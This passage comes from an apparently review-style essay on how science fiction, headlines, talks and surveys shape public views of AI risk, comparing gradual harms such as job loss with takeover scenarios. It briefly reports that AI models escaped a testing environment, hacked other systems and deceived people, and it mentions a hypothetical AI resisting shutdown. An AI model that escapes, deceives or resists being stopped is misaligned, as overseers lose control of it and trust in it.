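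Participants in experiments about AI may also draw on science fiction they already know. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) warn of this in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, which calls for using experiments to predict how future technologies will affect people's behaviour. Someone who has just read a story about software in a benefits office may still be thinking of the Terminator when a researcher asks how worried she is about AI. Her answer would then reflect many years of takeover plots as well as one short story about gradual harm. Asking her specifically about benefits software would help.

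## Experiments with non-fiction warnings about near and distant harms

Several researchers have tested warnings about AI using headlines, arguments and talks. These formats had no characters or plot, so the results are only indirect evidence about fiction. They are useful here because some of the experiments compared everyday harms, such as losing a job, with catastrophes, such as human extinction, and none of the experiments with stories made that comparison.

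### Does talk of extinction distract people?

A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and criticises, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks. Some of the experts Chubb and colleagues interviewed also worried that stories about superintelligence distract from present risks. If this distraction hypothesis is right, each film about an AI takeover makes it a little harder to interest people in the risks of software used to administer welfare benefits.

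*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested the hypothesis with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

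The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points respectively, though the second increase could be due to chance.

One result did suggest that existential warnings distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and that many tests will produce a few striking results by chance. After they corrected for this, the difference narrowly missed significance. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which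 could easily be chance.

This is good evidence that a few headlines don't distract individual readers, but people can rate every danger highly without having to choose between them. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the experiments also don't show what happens to funding or regulators' attention. Film studios have limited budgets too, so a takeover film may use up the money needed for a film about benefits software, even if it leaves viewers just as worried about that software.

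Whatever they had read, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. They also expected both kinds to have about the same impact if they happened, which is odd because an existential harm could end humanity. Perhaps many people did not picture that outcome very concretely.

### What makes people want to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something about AI, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, those about children also did well, and those about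 existential risk came last.

Forcing people to choose stops them from rating everything highly, but it produces only relative scores. A warning about jobs could rank first even if nobody meant to sign anything, and a warning about extinction could rank low even if it alarmed many people. In focus groups, participants cared a lot about their jobs but rarely saw the problem as political, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

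Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. A single sentence about an AI therapist who made someone doubt what was real did so badly that it pulled down the whole mental health average. Trippenbach and colleagues class it as storytelling, but one sentence is hardly a fair test of stories. They also write in their summary that existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

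The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, which do campaigning, communications and policy work. They wanted to find out how to mobilise the public, which gave them a reason to want one theme to win clearly. They had no obvious reason to want the extinction theme to lose, since they take that danger seriously themselves.

A British trial ranked job losses lower than Trippenbach and colleagues' study did. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, had proposed testing messages. The online post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports the lab's trial, which in March 2026 measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about various harms. On the trial's index, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. Trippenbach and colleagues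 had not included the environment, so the two rankings conflict less than they seem to, and extinction did badly in both. More than a quarter of the British participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure combines all of them, so it doesn't show which harm persuaded them.

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng objects to organisations that survey people to find out what will turn them against AI. He thinks the public already has a much worse impression of data centres' environmental impact than the facts justify. Even if he is wrong about data centres, how well a message mobilises people does not show how likely the harm is. A screenwriter who chose a subject from these rankings therefore could not assume that the harm was likely.

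### Three explanations for the weakness of extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why the risk of extinction motivates people so little. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they avoid the subject. People also underestimate exponential growth, which makes a scenario like *AI 2027* feel unrealistic. Finally, people engage more easily with information that relates to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

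The message test can't distinguish between these explanations, because a message about extinction differs from one about jobs in all three ways. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the explanations from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that the explanations apply to AI. Still, some of their results fit one explanation better than another.

The theory that people avoid thinking about death fits these results rather poorly. When focus groups discussed children, they kept bringing up two teenage suicides that news reports had linked to chatbots, which seemed to make the subject more urgent. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also did better than messages about extinction. The theory could still hold if people mainly avoid thinking about their own deaths, which the test did not separate from other people's.

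The test did not vary how fast AI was improving. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang came a little closer in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), an experiment with 2,440 American adults. They told three groups that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. Only the 2060 group was significantly more worried about losing their jobs than the group without a date, as UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports. If people were calm only because they thought the change was far off, the 2026 group should have been the most worried. The researchers suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible. None of the dates changed support for policies such as retraining or a universal basic income.

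A date alone does little to make a danger feel near, which may be why it had less effect than the personal stories in *The As-If Machine*. Still, the result suggests that a slow change can worry people even when it isn't imminent, which is mildly encouraging for stories about gradual harm.

Personal reference fits the message test best, because most people have a job or know a child. But the strongest response to both themes came from people aged 65 and over with adult children, many of whom must have retired. People without children also ranked the children theme second. Both groups may have been thinking more about people they care about than about themselves, and concern for others was one of the things that moved people to act in the British trial. Trippenbach and colleagues also stretch personal reference to explain the effect of *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, noting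 that many people then remembered the Second World War. If a memory of a different war counts as a personal reference, it is hard to think of a successful film that would contradict the theory.

The post about the British trial wrongly credits Trippenbach and colleagues with a third reason, that extinction leaves nobody to rescue. This reason is still worth considering for fiction. Takeover films avoid the problem by keeping some people alive to fight back, so extinction may be a weaker subject for a petition than for a film.

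### Changing people's estimates

The research group AI Impacts asked about belief instead of action. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls the group ran with about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again.

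In the first poll, 21 people lowered their estimates, only 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. The organisers think this is because they listed counterarguments under each argument. In the main poll, which had no counterarguments, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them, and the average rose by only about 1.3%. Some of the changes must be noise, since it is hard to set a slider to the same number twice. The first poll was small, but it suggests that reading counterarguments matters a lot. A courtroom drama that gives the AI company's lawyer some good arguments might reassure its audience in the same way.

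One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, claiming only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, although it was the third worst at raising estimates. So viewers may call a film about AI convincing without having changed their minds.

The argument that experts are worried did worst. It included 5% as an example of experts' estimates of the chance of extinction, and a commenter suggested that people shifted towards that number. Half the participants had initially put the chance at 11% or higher, so the 5% figure may have reassured them.

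Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control raised estimates more than arguments about dangerous new beings. This may favor gradual stories, but AI Impacts counted arguments about catastrophic tools and about the speed of change among the human processes, and neither has to involve a gradual route. Each argument had only about 45 readers in the main poll, so a second poll could easily rank them differently.

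Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly gave each one of four readings: a vivid scenario of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a piece by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, or a *WIRED* article about AI that did not mention existential risk. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. Their views moved slightly towards concern, if at all, and the vivid scenario did not shift them significantly more than the *WIRED* article.

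Only 87 experts continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so Field could have detected only a large difference. Some readers objected to extrapolation from graphs, and one complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another said the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI and not from slow harms that accumulate, such as fake news and rising inequality.

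Ordinary readers were easier to influence in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026). In one part of the study, 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and afterwards took a darker view of AI's effect on society. The evidence for this change is very strong, as the answers were about 147,000 times more likely if views had shifted than if they had not. The readers also had less faith in safety testing, but the questions about it were different before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order, so the later questions may simply have prompted more doubt.

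The warning had little or no effect on these readers' views about AI replacing human workers, and the result for losing control of AI was inconclusive. A text can apparently make people gloomier about AI in general without convincing them of a particular harm. Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with people who read something else.

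Their main experiment did have such a comparison. Another 718 people read neutral explanations of either chatbots or recommendation systems. Some read versions with human-like wording, such as that models "think", while others read versions that described the mechanisms. When the results for both technologies were combined, the evidence favoured little or no difference on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. In a story, what an AI does may therefore matter more than whether the characters talk about it as a person. But Hou and colleagues did not test the effect of an actor's face and voice, which make a machine seem far more human than a verb does.

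The largest headline result comes from an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

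The change is smaller than it sounds, because people chose from seven broad bands and the median moved up by one. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. The figures cover the 89 people who completed both surveys, out of an audience of about 180. They had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, and their estimates were high before it began, whereas the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey said 5%. There was no control group, one of the two researchers was the speaker, and some people may have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to him.

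Audience members responded differently depending on how much they already knew about the subject. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. If films work in the same way, they should most influence people who haven't yet thought about AI risk, although few people now are new to the takeover plot.

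### A near harm is not a gradual route

Extinction came last in both rankings of what makes people act, yet a talk about it at Harvard raised listeners' estimates of its likelihood. These results are compatible because belief, concern and willingness to act are different things. Suppose a mother goes to the talk and raises her estimate of the chance of extinction from 10% to 20%. She may still worry more about the chatbot her son talks to every night, and the only petition she signs may be against a data centre down the road. She would count as persuaded in the Harvard experiment but as not mobilised by extinction in Trippenbach and colleagues' test. The warnings also ranged from a one-line message in a paid survey to an hour-long talk in a lecture hall.

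Gradual stories are about jobs and families, but this doesn't mean they will do better than takeover plots. A message about jobs warns people only that they may lose their work, while a gradual route continues to further harms. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, job losses are only a step on the way to catastrophe, and Jedlička treats gradual disempowerment as a kind of existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues could have classified the same story under jobs or under existential risk, depending on where it ended.

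None of these experiments tested whether people see how a near harm could lead to a distant one. In Hoes and Gilardi's data, answers about immediate and existential risks formed two distinct groups, so people may not ordinarily connect the two. Campaigns can also fail to connect them. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about present harms will lead to safety tests and audits that also protect against catastrophe, but they admit that it could lead only to age limits on chatbots.

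The nearest thing to a test of a gradual route is a message that the research firm Engagious tried on focus groups of liberals and conservatives. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) describes a script that began with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, and then moved on to future catastrophes. In the first round, in July, the script supported its claims about catastrophes by citing warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of AI companies, which did not convince conservatives. By the second round, in August, OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed testing environment, an incident that, according to Fortune (2026), led more than 1,100 employees of AI companies to sign an open letter. Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how a model had got out, hacked others and deceived people. Most participants had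 not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed the future dangers as scaremongering.

Engagious gives no figures and did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, which also differed in other ways. The second included an acknowledgment that AI risk sounds like Hollywood, which may be why participants started mentioning *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It also lacked an explanation of how lost jobs might lead to catastrophe. The catastrophe became believable because a machine broke out, which is much closer to a takeover plot than to harm in a benefits office.

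## Surveys linking viewing habits to views of AI

An experiment can measure how watching 18 minutes of *The Hunger Games* changes someone's opinions, but most people have been watching robots on screen since childhood. Cultivation theory, which the communication scholar George Gerbner and his colleagues developed in the 1970s, deals with such long-term exposure, predicting that people who watch a lot of television slowly come to see the world as television shows it. For example, someone who watches crime dramas every night may overestimate how many people are murdered. According to EBSCO's *Cultivation theory*, viewing can change general beliefs about the world and attitudes to specific subjects, such as the rule of law, and the change is greater when people have little experience of the subject.

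If that is right, heavy viewers of science fiction should be especially likely to fear an AI takeover, which nobody has lived through. But the theory assumes that the stories are mostly alike. AURA Lab's *Cultivation theory* notes that the theory dates from a time when three American networks told broadly similar stories, and that it fits streaming less well. Researchers also disagree about whether to measure all viewing or only one genre.

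### Science fiction fans and support for AI

For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again six months later. They asked how often people watched science fiction, followed technology news and talked about technology. They also asked whether people supported developing AI, funding AI research with public money, or banning AI. Because the same people answered twice, the researchers could check whether science fiction viewers held different views at the start and whether their views later changed.

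Watching science fiction had no clear overall link with support for AI or with changes in that support. When people wrote down the first thing that AI brought to mind, 11% mentioned science fiction, often a menacing example such as *The Terminator*. Regular viewers of science fiction were more likely to mention it, but no more likely than others to describe AI as a danger.

Technology news had a clearer link to support for AI. On a scale from 0 to 4, support rose about 0.3 points more among people who followed such news nearly every day than among those who rarely did. Of 114 news stories from those months, 55% presented AI as progress and 33% as a threat. Because the news leaned toward progress, it fits cultivation theory better than science fiction does.

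The effect of science fiction may also depend on what else people do. Among regular followers of technology news, Brewer and colleagues estimated that science fiction fans would score 2.89 on the scale and people who never watched it 2.30. Among the fans, the estimates were 1.77 for those who often talked about technology and 2.65 for those who never did. The researchers suspect that frightening stories make better conversation. But all these combinations together explained less than 1% of the differences in people's attitudes, so they can't matter much.

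*The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy* (Duan, Ma'rof and Zaremohzzabieh, 2024) reviews nine studies and concludes that negative portrayals significantly increase fear of AI. One of the few figures it gives for this is a correlation of 0.06 between watching science fiction and fearing robots and AI, from a survey of about 1,500 Americans. This means that viewing accounts for about 0.4% of the differences in fear. The review also seems to count this survey twice, under two sets of authors.

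A small study found a stronger link in the other direction. Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen. The more they had seen, the less negative they were about robots, with a correlation of −0.28. Only three films were individually linked to attitudes towards robots, and all three have likeable robots. One is *WALL-E*, so a film can show the damage done by dependence on machines and still have an audience that is fond of robots.

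However, nearly half of these people were at a film event in London and filled in the questionnaire just before entering a room to meet a robot that copied their facial expressions. Few people who dislike robots would have gone in. Riek and colleagues also acknowledge that science fiction fans may already have been interested in technology.

In February 2024, 1,015 American adults answered an online survey about uploading human minds to computers and making other planets habitable, neither of which is possible yet. Frequent viewers of science fiction were more in favour of both. On a scale from 0 to 4, support for mind uploading was 0.31 points higher for each of the three steps up in viewing frequency, even though the *Black Mirror* episode "White Christmas" portrayed it as horrible. Frequent viewers were no more likely to think that mind uploading would happen. People who felt more immersed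 in science fiction were slightly more likely to expect it, but the researchers gave infrequent viewers an immersion score of zero, so this measure partly reflects how much people watched. Again, support was more strongly linked to following the news than to watching fiction.

These surveys give little reason to think that science fiction in general makes people afraid of AI. This doesn't refute cultivation theory, because the genre has no single message. Most of the robot servants that Saffari and colleagues counted were loyal, and a keen viewer has probably seen both loyal and disloyal ones. Researchers could test the theory better by asking people which stories they had watched and whether any resembled "Common People". They would also need recent data, because few people had talked to a capable chatbot when Brewer and colleagues did their survey. Now that many have, the theory predicts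 that fiction will have less influence on their views of chatbots, but perhaps not on their views of automated benefits systems, which most people never see from the inside.

### Killer robots and lost jobs

Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020 about particular beliefs rather than general support. AI brought killer robots to mind for 43% of them, but only 19% thought AI could take over the world. More thought it could replace human jobs (51%) or carry out surveillance (44%). People can apparently picture a takeover without believing it is possible.

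People who said they learned about AI from entertainment were more likely than others to think it could replace jobs or carry out surveillance, but no more likely to think it could take over the world. The pattern was much the same for people who learned about it from the news. Cultivation theory would most readily predict a link between entertainment and the belief that AI could take over.

Nader and colleagues also compared people who thought entertainment portrays AI realistically with people who thought it doesn't, a rough measure of perceived realism. Their counts give these percentages:

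| Belief | Portrayals are realistic | Portrayals are unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| I could feel affection for an AI | 42% | 15% |
| AI could take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI could carry out surveillance | 45% | 59% |

The article overstates two of these differences. It says people in the first group were nearly four times more likely to imagine affection for an AI, but 42% is less than three times 15%. The article's figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the number who said yes divided by the number who said no. The article also treats the difference on takeovers as firmly established, reporting a probability of 0.005 that chance alone would produce one so large. The counts printed beside that figure give a probability of about 0.19, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

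The results for jobs and surveillance are more solid, and they matter more for gradual harm. People who found AI on screen realistic were less likely to believe in these two everyday harms. Nader and colleagues suggest that this is because films focus on destructive robots and love stories, while the news covers jobs and privacy. If so, a believable drama about a benefits office might fill a gap. But people who found screen AI realistic were also more optimistic about AI, and someone who already likes AI may be more likely both to find its portrayals realistic and to dismiss its dangers. Respondents may also have been thinking of different programmes. Of the titles in the survey, *Black Mirror* had the most realistic AI according to respondents, with 57% calling it realistic, compared with 35% for the *Terminator* films.

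### Why viewers and non-viewers can differ

Suppose that 80 of 100 older people and 20 of 100 younger people watch a television drama about the benefits office, and that 60% of the older people and 20% of the younger people worry about AI taking jobs, whether or not they watch it. Among the 100 viewers, 48 older people and 4 younger people are worried, or 52%. Among the 100 non-viewers, 12 older people and 16 younger people are worried, or 28%. A newspaper could report that viewers are nearly twice as worried as non-viewers, even though the drama has not changed anyone's mind.

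Researchers can control for age by comparing people of the same age. Brewer and colleagues adjusted for age, education, income, politics and several other factors, but nobody can adjust for a cause they haven't measured. People's views of AI can also influence what they watch. A caseworker who hears that her office is about to buy AI software may watch a drama about it because she is already worried. Interviewing her before and after it airs would help, unless she hears the news between the two interviews. Only an experiment in which people are randomly assigned to watch or not avoids both problems.

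### Fears of gradual and sudden harm

Surveys are better at showing what people fear than where the fear came from. For *Scary Robots*, published in 2019, Cave and colleagues surveyed 1,078 people in the UK about the four hopes and four fears that Cave and Dihal had found in stories about AI. The results for the fears were:

| Fear, as the survey described it | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
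|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence: people rely too much on machines, which replace them in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Uprising: computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Alienation: people prefer AI's company to each other's | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Inhumanity: people become more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

Obsolescence, the fear closest to a gradual route, was already slightly ahead of an uprising, the fear closest to a takeover plot. The gap was wider when people considered their own lives. Depending on age group, 33% to 40% expected obsolescence to affect them personally, while 20% to 23% expected an uprising to. The comparison is rough, because computers could also gradually become more powerful than people, and the description of obsolescence covers several problems. Cave and colleagues acknowledge that obsolescence overlaps with alienation.

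Almost half of the respondents (48%) thought AI would probably make daily life easier by doing more tasks for them. This hope was the most widely expected outcome, and gradual routes to harm often start this way. Most respondents (62%) disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and one wrote, "Who is going to ask me?" A story that shows ordinary people making the decisions would have to overcome this feeling of powerlessness or use it to explain why nobody objects.

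*Study Report*, by Travis M., presents newer results from the website Clearer Thinking, which asked 403 Americans in October 2025 to rate 16 concerns from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, followed by job losses. Ceding control to AI ranked seventh. The survey defined ceding control as AI taking over more and more functions of society while people lose their say, which is very close to a gradual route to harm. Superintelligence ranked thirteenth, but the gap between the two is not reliable because both belong to a large middle group with similar scores. Both averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned").

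People who worried about one of the 16 problems also tended to worry about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48. Fear of gradual harm and fear of superintelligence therefore don't seem to compete, much as Hoes and Gilardi found with their headlines. Age, education, politics and knowledge of AI only weakly predicted how worried people were overall. Brewer and colleagues, by contrast, found more support for AI among Democrats and people with more education, but someone can support a technology and still worry about it. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that research on the subject is fragmented and that the concept of AI keeps changing, which is another reason not to infer a trend from surveys with different questions.

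Clearer Thinking also tested whether explaining a concern makes people more worried about it. About half the participants read a single sentence on each concern, and the rest also read a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence explained why a machine told to make money would resist being stopped, and the one for ceding control described software that chooses adverts and videos. The longer descriptions raised concern by only 0.14 points on average, which could be due to chance. Participants rated how concerned they were, not how likely the harm was, so this result doesn't contradict Tversky and Kahneman's finding that adding causes made events seem more likely. Most participants also said they already knew a moderate amount about AI.

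Before reading about any of the concerns in the Clearer Thinking survey, 55% of respondents reported high concern about AI's effects on society, but only 35% about its effects on their own lives. The risk is apparently familiar but psychologically distant, and Ashkinaze and colleagues tried to make it feel closer by making people the main characters. The survey respondents also didn't have to weigh AI against the cost of living or health care, so their high concern doesn't mean that AI was a priority for them.

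## What people say in interviews about fictional AI futures

Survey respondents who say they are worried about AI may be thinking of a killer robot or of a benefits form that no human will read, and an interviewer can ask which. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) reports interviews with 60 university students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom were studying science or engineering or working in IT. Thirty of the interviews took place between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the other 30 between October 2024 and February 2025.

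### Picturing a future and expecting it

The interviews separated what students could imagine from what they expected. The students first described two futures involving AI and robots, one bad and one good, however unlikely. In another part of the interview, they said what they expected to happen.

The bad futures the students described came largely from films. One student pictured everything in flames and people running from robots, and thought this was "probably some kind of movie reference", though he didn't know the title. Another said, "Like the Matrix!" About a third of the students used titles as shorthand like this and left the interviewer to fill in the rest. Of the 60 students, 50 mentioned science fiction unprompted, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those had brought it up themselves.

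Only two students thought science fiction was highly realistic, and only six called it entirely unrealistic. Most thought it contained some truth but exaggerated it greatly, and several said films exaggerate because they need conflict to attract an audience. The students typically thought the worst outcomes were only partly possible and placed them 100 to 200 years away.

The questions may have encouraged such distant answers. The interviewers asked about the next 50 to 100 years, and about robots as well as AI, which is more likely to bring *The Terminator* to mind than a question about office software in the next year. The students are also a small group from one city, and Vicsek and Pinter point out that young people have probably seen more dystopian stories than older people, and that educated young people may be less afraid of AI. The counts therefore can't be applied to Hungarians in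 general.

The good futures were vaguer than the bad ones and closer to the present. Students mentioned better health care, robots that do the dishes and houses that obey spoken commands. More than half said that a bad future was easier to talk about. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and blame a shortage of stories about good futures. Some students gave a similar explanation, but it may also be harder to describe a whole society in which life has improved than to describe one disaster. The article includes no figures for how detailed the answers were, and "Like the Matrix!", said of a bad future, is no more detailed than "healthcare and education would be much better".

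An experiment by Appel and colleagues gives this explanation some support. *Robot & Frank* gave students a clearer idea of care robots but hardly made them more willing to use one.

Nearly all the bad futures the article quotes are end states. One student imagined people sitting at home all day "like in WALL-E", with nothing useful left to do because machines do it all. This could come about gradually, but she doesn't say how it would happen. Anyone who knows only the end state will find it hard to recognise the early steps towards it.

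### Nanobots, clones and modified crops

Nearly twenty years earlier, British researchers had also studied how people use films to talk about other technologies. In *Science fiction fears?* (Hughes and Kitzinger, 2008), 133 people in 20 focus groups discussed genetically modified crops, stem cell research and cloning, and nanotechnology (engineering on a tiny scale). Participants named more than 40 books and films, mostly as shorthand, metaphors or jokes and seldom as predictions.

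Participants worried least about nanotechnology, the technology they linked most closely to fiction. They worried most about GM crops but could hardly think of any fiction about them. When the researchers pressed one group for an example, someone suggested *Jack and the Beanstalk*. When someone in another group brought up *The Day of the Triffids*, a story about killer plants, another participant replied with a worry about dependence that had nothing to do with the story, saying that the frightening thing was a large company's profits, because whoever grows the crop can then use only that company's chemicals.

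This shows that people can worry a great deal about a technology without a film prompting them. It doesn't prove that fiction has no effect on fear, since people eat GM crops, which had also had a lot of hostile news coverage.

Only one group clearly confused fact and fiction. Its members had never heard of stem cell research, and they used films to work out what human cloning was. They thought a clone would be the same age as the original and would blink at the same moment. After a researcher explained the science, they concluded that they had got the wrong idea from films. Fiction seems to influence people most when they know little about a subject from other sources.

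### When a real worry sounds like a film

Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss a real concern about AI because it resembles a science fiction plot. This is their inference, and they don't describe a student doing it. It is plausible, though, because viewers learn from films what a danger looks like and also that films exaggerate. For example, a caseworker might complain that nobody in her office can overrule the software any more, and a friend might laugh and say it sounds like *The Terminator*. The friend has good reason to doubt the film, but that has no bearing on whether the office has a working appeals process.

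A real example comes from the British focus groups, where a woman whom the researchers call Olive said the phrase "Franken foods" always made her laugh because it made her think of monster carrots chasing people down the street. Laughing at that image is a fair reply to a fear of monstrous food, but it doesn't address the complaint about chemicals.

Newspapers made similar jokes. In *Media Discourses and Framing of Risk*, Hughes, Kitzinger and Murdock (2008) examined six months of the British press in 2004 and found references to fiction in 26% of articles about nanotechnology, though this was only about ten articles. Across the three technologies they studied, journalists often used such references to mock people's fears. One headline in *The Times* dismissed worries about "grey goo", a mass of self-copying nanobots, as "just fiction".

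Scientists and officials can also dismiss worries as science fiction. *Questioning the sci-fi alibi* (Kitzinger, 2010) uses interviews with scientists and policy-makers, along with official documents, to argue that blaming fiction for public fears is often a way to dismiss them as irrational. Kitzinger also found little strong evidence for many claims about fiction's harmful effects. Her article is about how experts talk about the public, so it can't show how often audiences dismiss their own worries as science fiction.

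A few of the Budapest students went further and said they had become more favourable to AI because they found the films too negative. Vicsek and Pinter call this a boomerang effect. The evidence for it is the students' own accounts of how their views changed, and some of them might have come to like AI anyway. If the effect is real, another takeover film could make a few viewers less receptive to a sensible warning.

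People can also put off thinking about a harm by assuming that engineers will soon fix it. In two focus groups for *Breaching the Future* (2019), researchers described an ideal automated home and then the same kind of home with its systems broken. Participants often dismissed the problems as temporary technical limitations. They could well be right about each fault, but in a gradual route to harm, engineers may fix every fault people notice while everyone becomes less able to manage without the system.

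### What changed after ChatGPT

In the first round of interviews, in 2021 and 2022, several students had used only assistants like Siri, which they didn't regard as real AI. By the second round, many had used ChatGPT or an image generator. Students now relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, job losses and whether decisions made with AI are fair. First-round students often assumed that AI would not produce real art any time soon, if ever. By the second round, this assumption had largely disappeared, and some students worried that AI was already moving into artists' work.

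After using AI, some students thought that a chatbot this fluent made the films more plausible, while others thought it exposed the films' exaggerations. The two rounds involved different students, and news coverage of AI had changed between them, so the comparison can't separate the effect of using AI from the effect of reading about it.

People can talk about everyday AI without such experience if an interviewer asks about it. *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues, 2021) describes two-hour interviews with 25 Americans about AI in policing, child welfare and health care, held before ChatGPT was released. Interviewees thought of Alexa and Fitbit more readily than of robots taking over, and hardly anyone mentioned Big Brother or *Minority Report*, a film about arresting people for crimes they have not yet committed.

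But the interviewees didn't notice the everyday harms either. Most welcomed surveillance as a way to catch criminals and child abusers, and one suggested implanting chips in children at risk so that social workers could monitor them all day. They thought accurate data would produce accurate results, and AI would do harm only if somebody intended it. The researchers work for the FrameWorks Institute, which advises campaigners on how to present social issues, and they were looking for such misunderstandings. Even so, the belief that harm must be intended is a serious obstacle for a story about gradual harm, because an audience that holds it may expect the benefits office story to reveal who rigged the software.

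Another step that people overlook is their own loss of skill. In its first round of focus groups in 2026, Engagious found the argument that AI is making people dumber was not very persuasive. Users didn't think it was happening to them, though they readily believed it was happening to children. A drama might avoid this problem, since viewers can watch a caseworker forget how to assess a claim without admitting to any loss of their own.

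### What makes a future believable

People in the British focus groups rarely treated a film as enough reason to worry. They pointed to real events, such as BSE (mad cow disease), the birth defects caused by the drug thalidomide, and the invasion of Iraq, which they cited as an example of government secrecy. The account of a real AI escape had a similar effect in Engagious's focus groups, and *The Capture* seemed less far-fetched once fake videos had become common.

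Personal experience could also shape how people understood fictional technology. Only one of the British groups, made up of Muslim women, had strong reservations about nanotechnology. They recalled science fiction in which machines recognise people on sight, and immediately connected it with the suspicion and new laws that Muslims had faced since the attacks of September 2001. They had not thought of such machines as a real prospect before, but they expected Muslims to be the people watched.

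Some participants also believed in a slippery slope because they thought they had already seen its early steps. They talked about ethical standards slowly eroding, and gave the example of women in their fifties and sixties having assisted pregnancies. Whether or not that is a harm, this is the closest that participants came to reasoning along a gradual route. A film about AI could draw on the same reasoning by opening with a change that viewers have lived through.

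Hughes and Kitzinger acknowledge that people's accounts of their own beliefs should be treated with some caution. Their participants wanted to appear intelligent, and many thought it ignorant to think of cloning in terms of a novel. A student in Budapest may likewise call films exaggerated to sound sensible to a researcher.

Interviews about a particular series would be more useful here than general questions about science fiction, but there seem to be very few. *Dystopian Realities* (2018) examines how fiction has influenced the views of surveillance held by scholars at the University of Giessen in Germany. It suggests that *Black Mirror* is compelling partly because the tragedy usually comes from people misusing technology, not from technology going rogue. That would help explain why Nader and colleagues' respondents found its AI the most realistic. But this is an academic reading of the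 episodes, and most of the scholars in the study had at least heard of dystopian fiction in their work. Researchers could learn more by asking ordinary viewers of "Common People" which of its price rises they could imagine paying.

### Hopeful visions or realistic warnings

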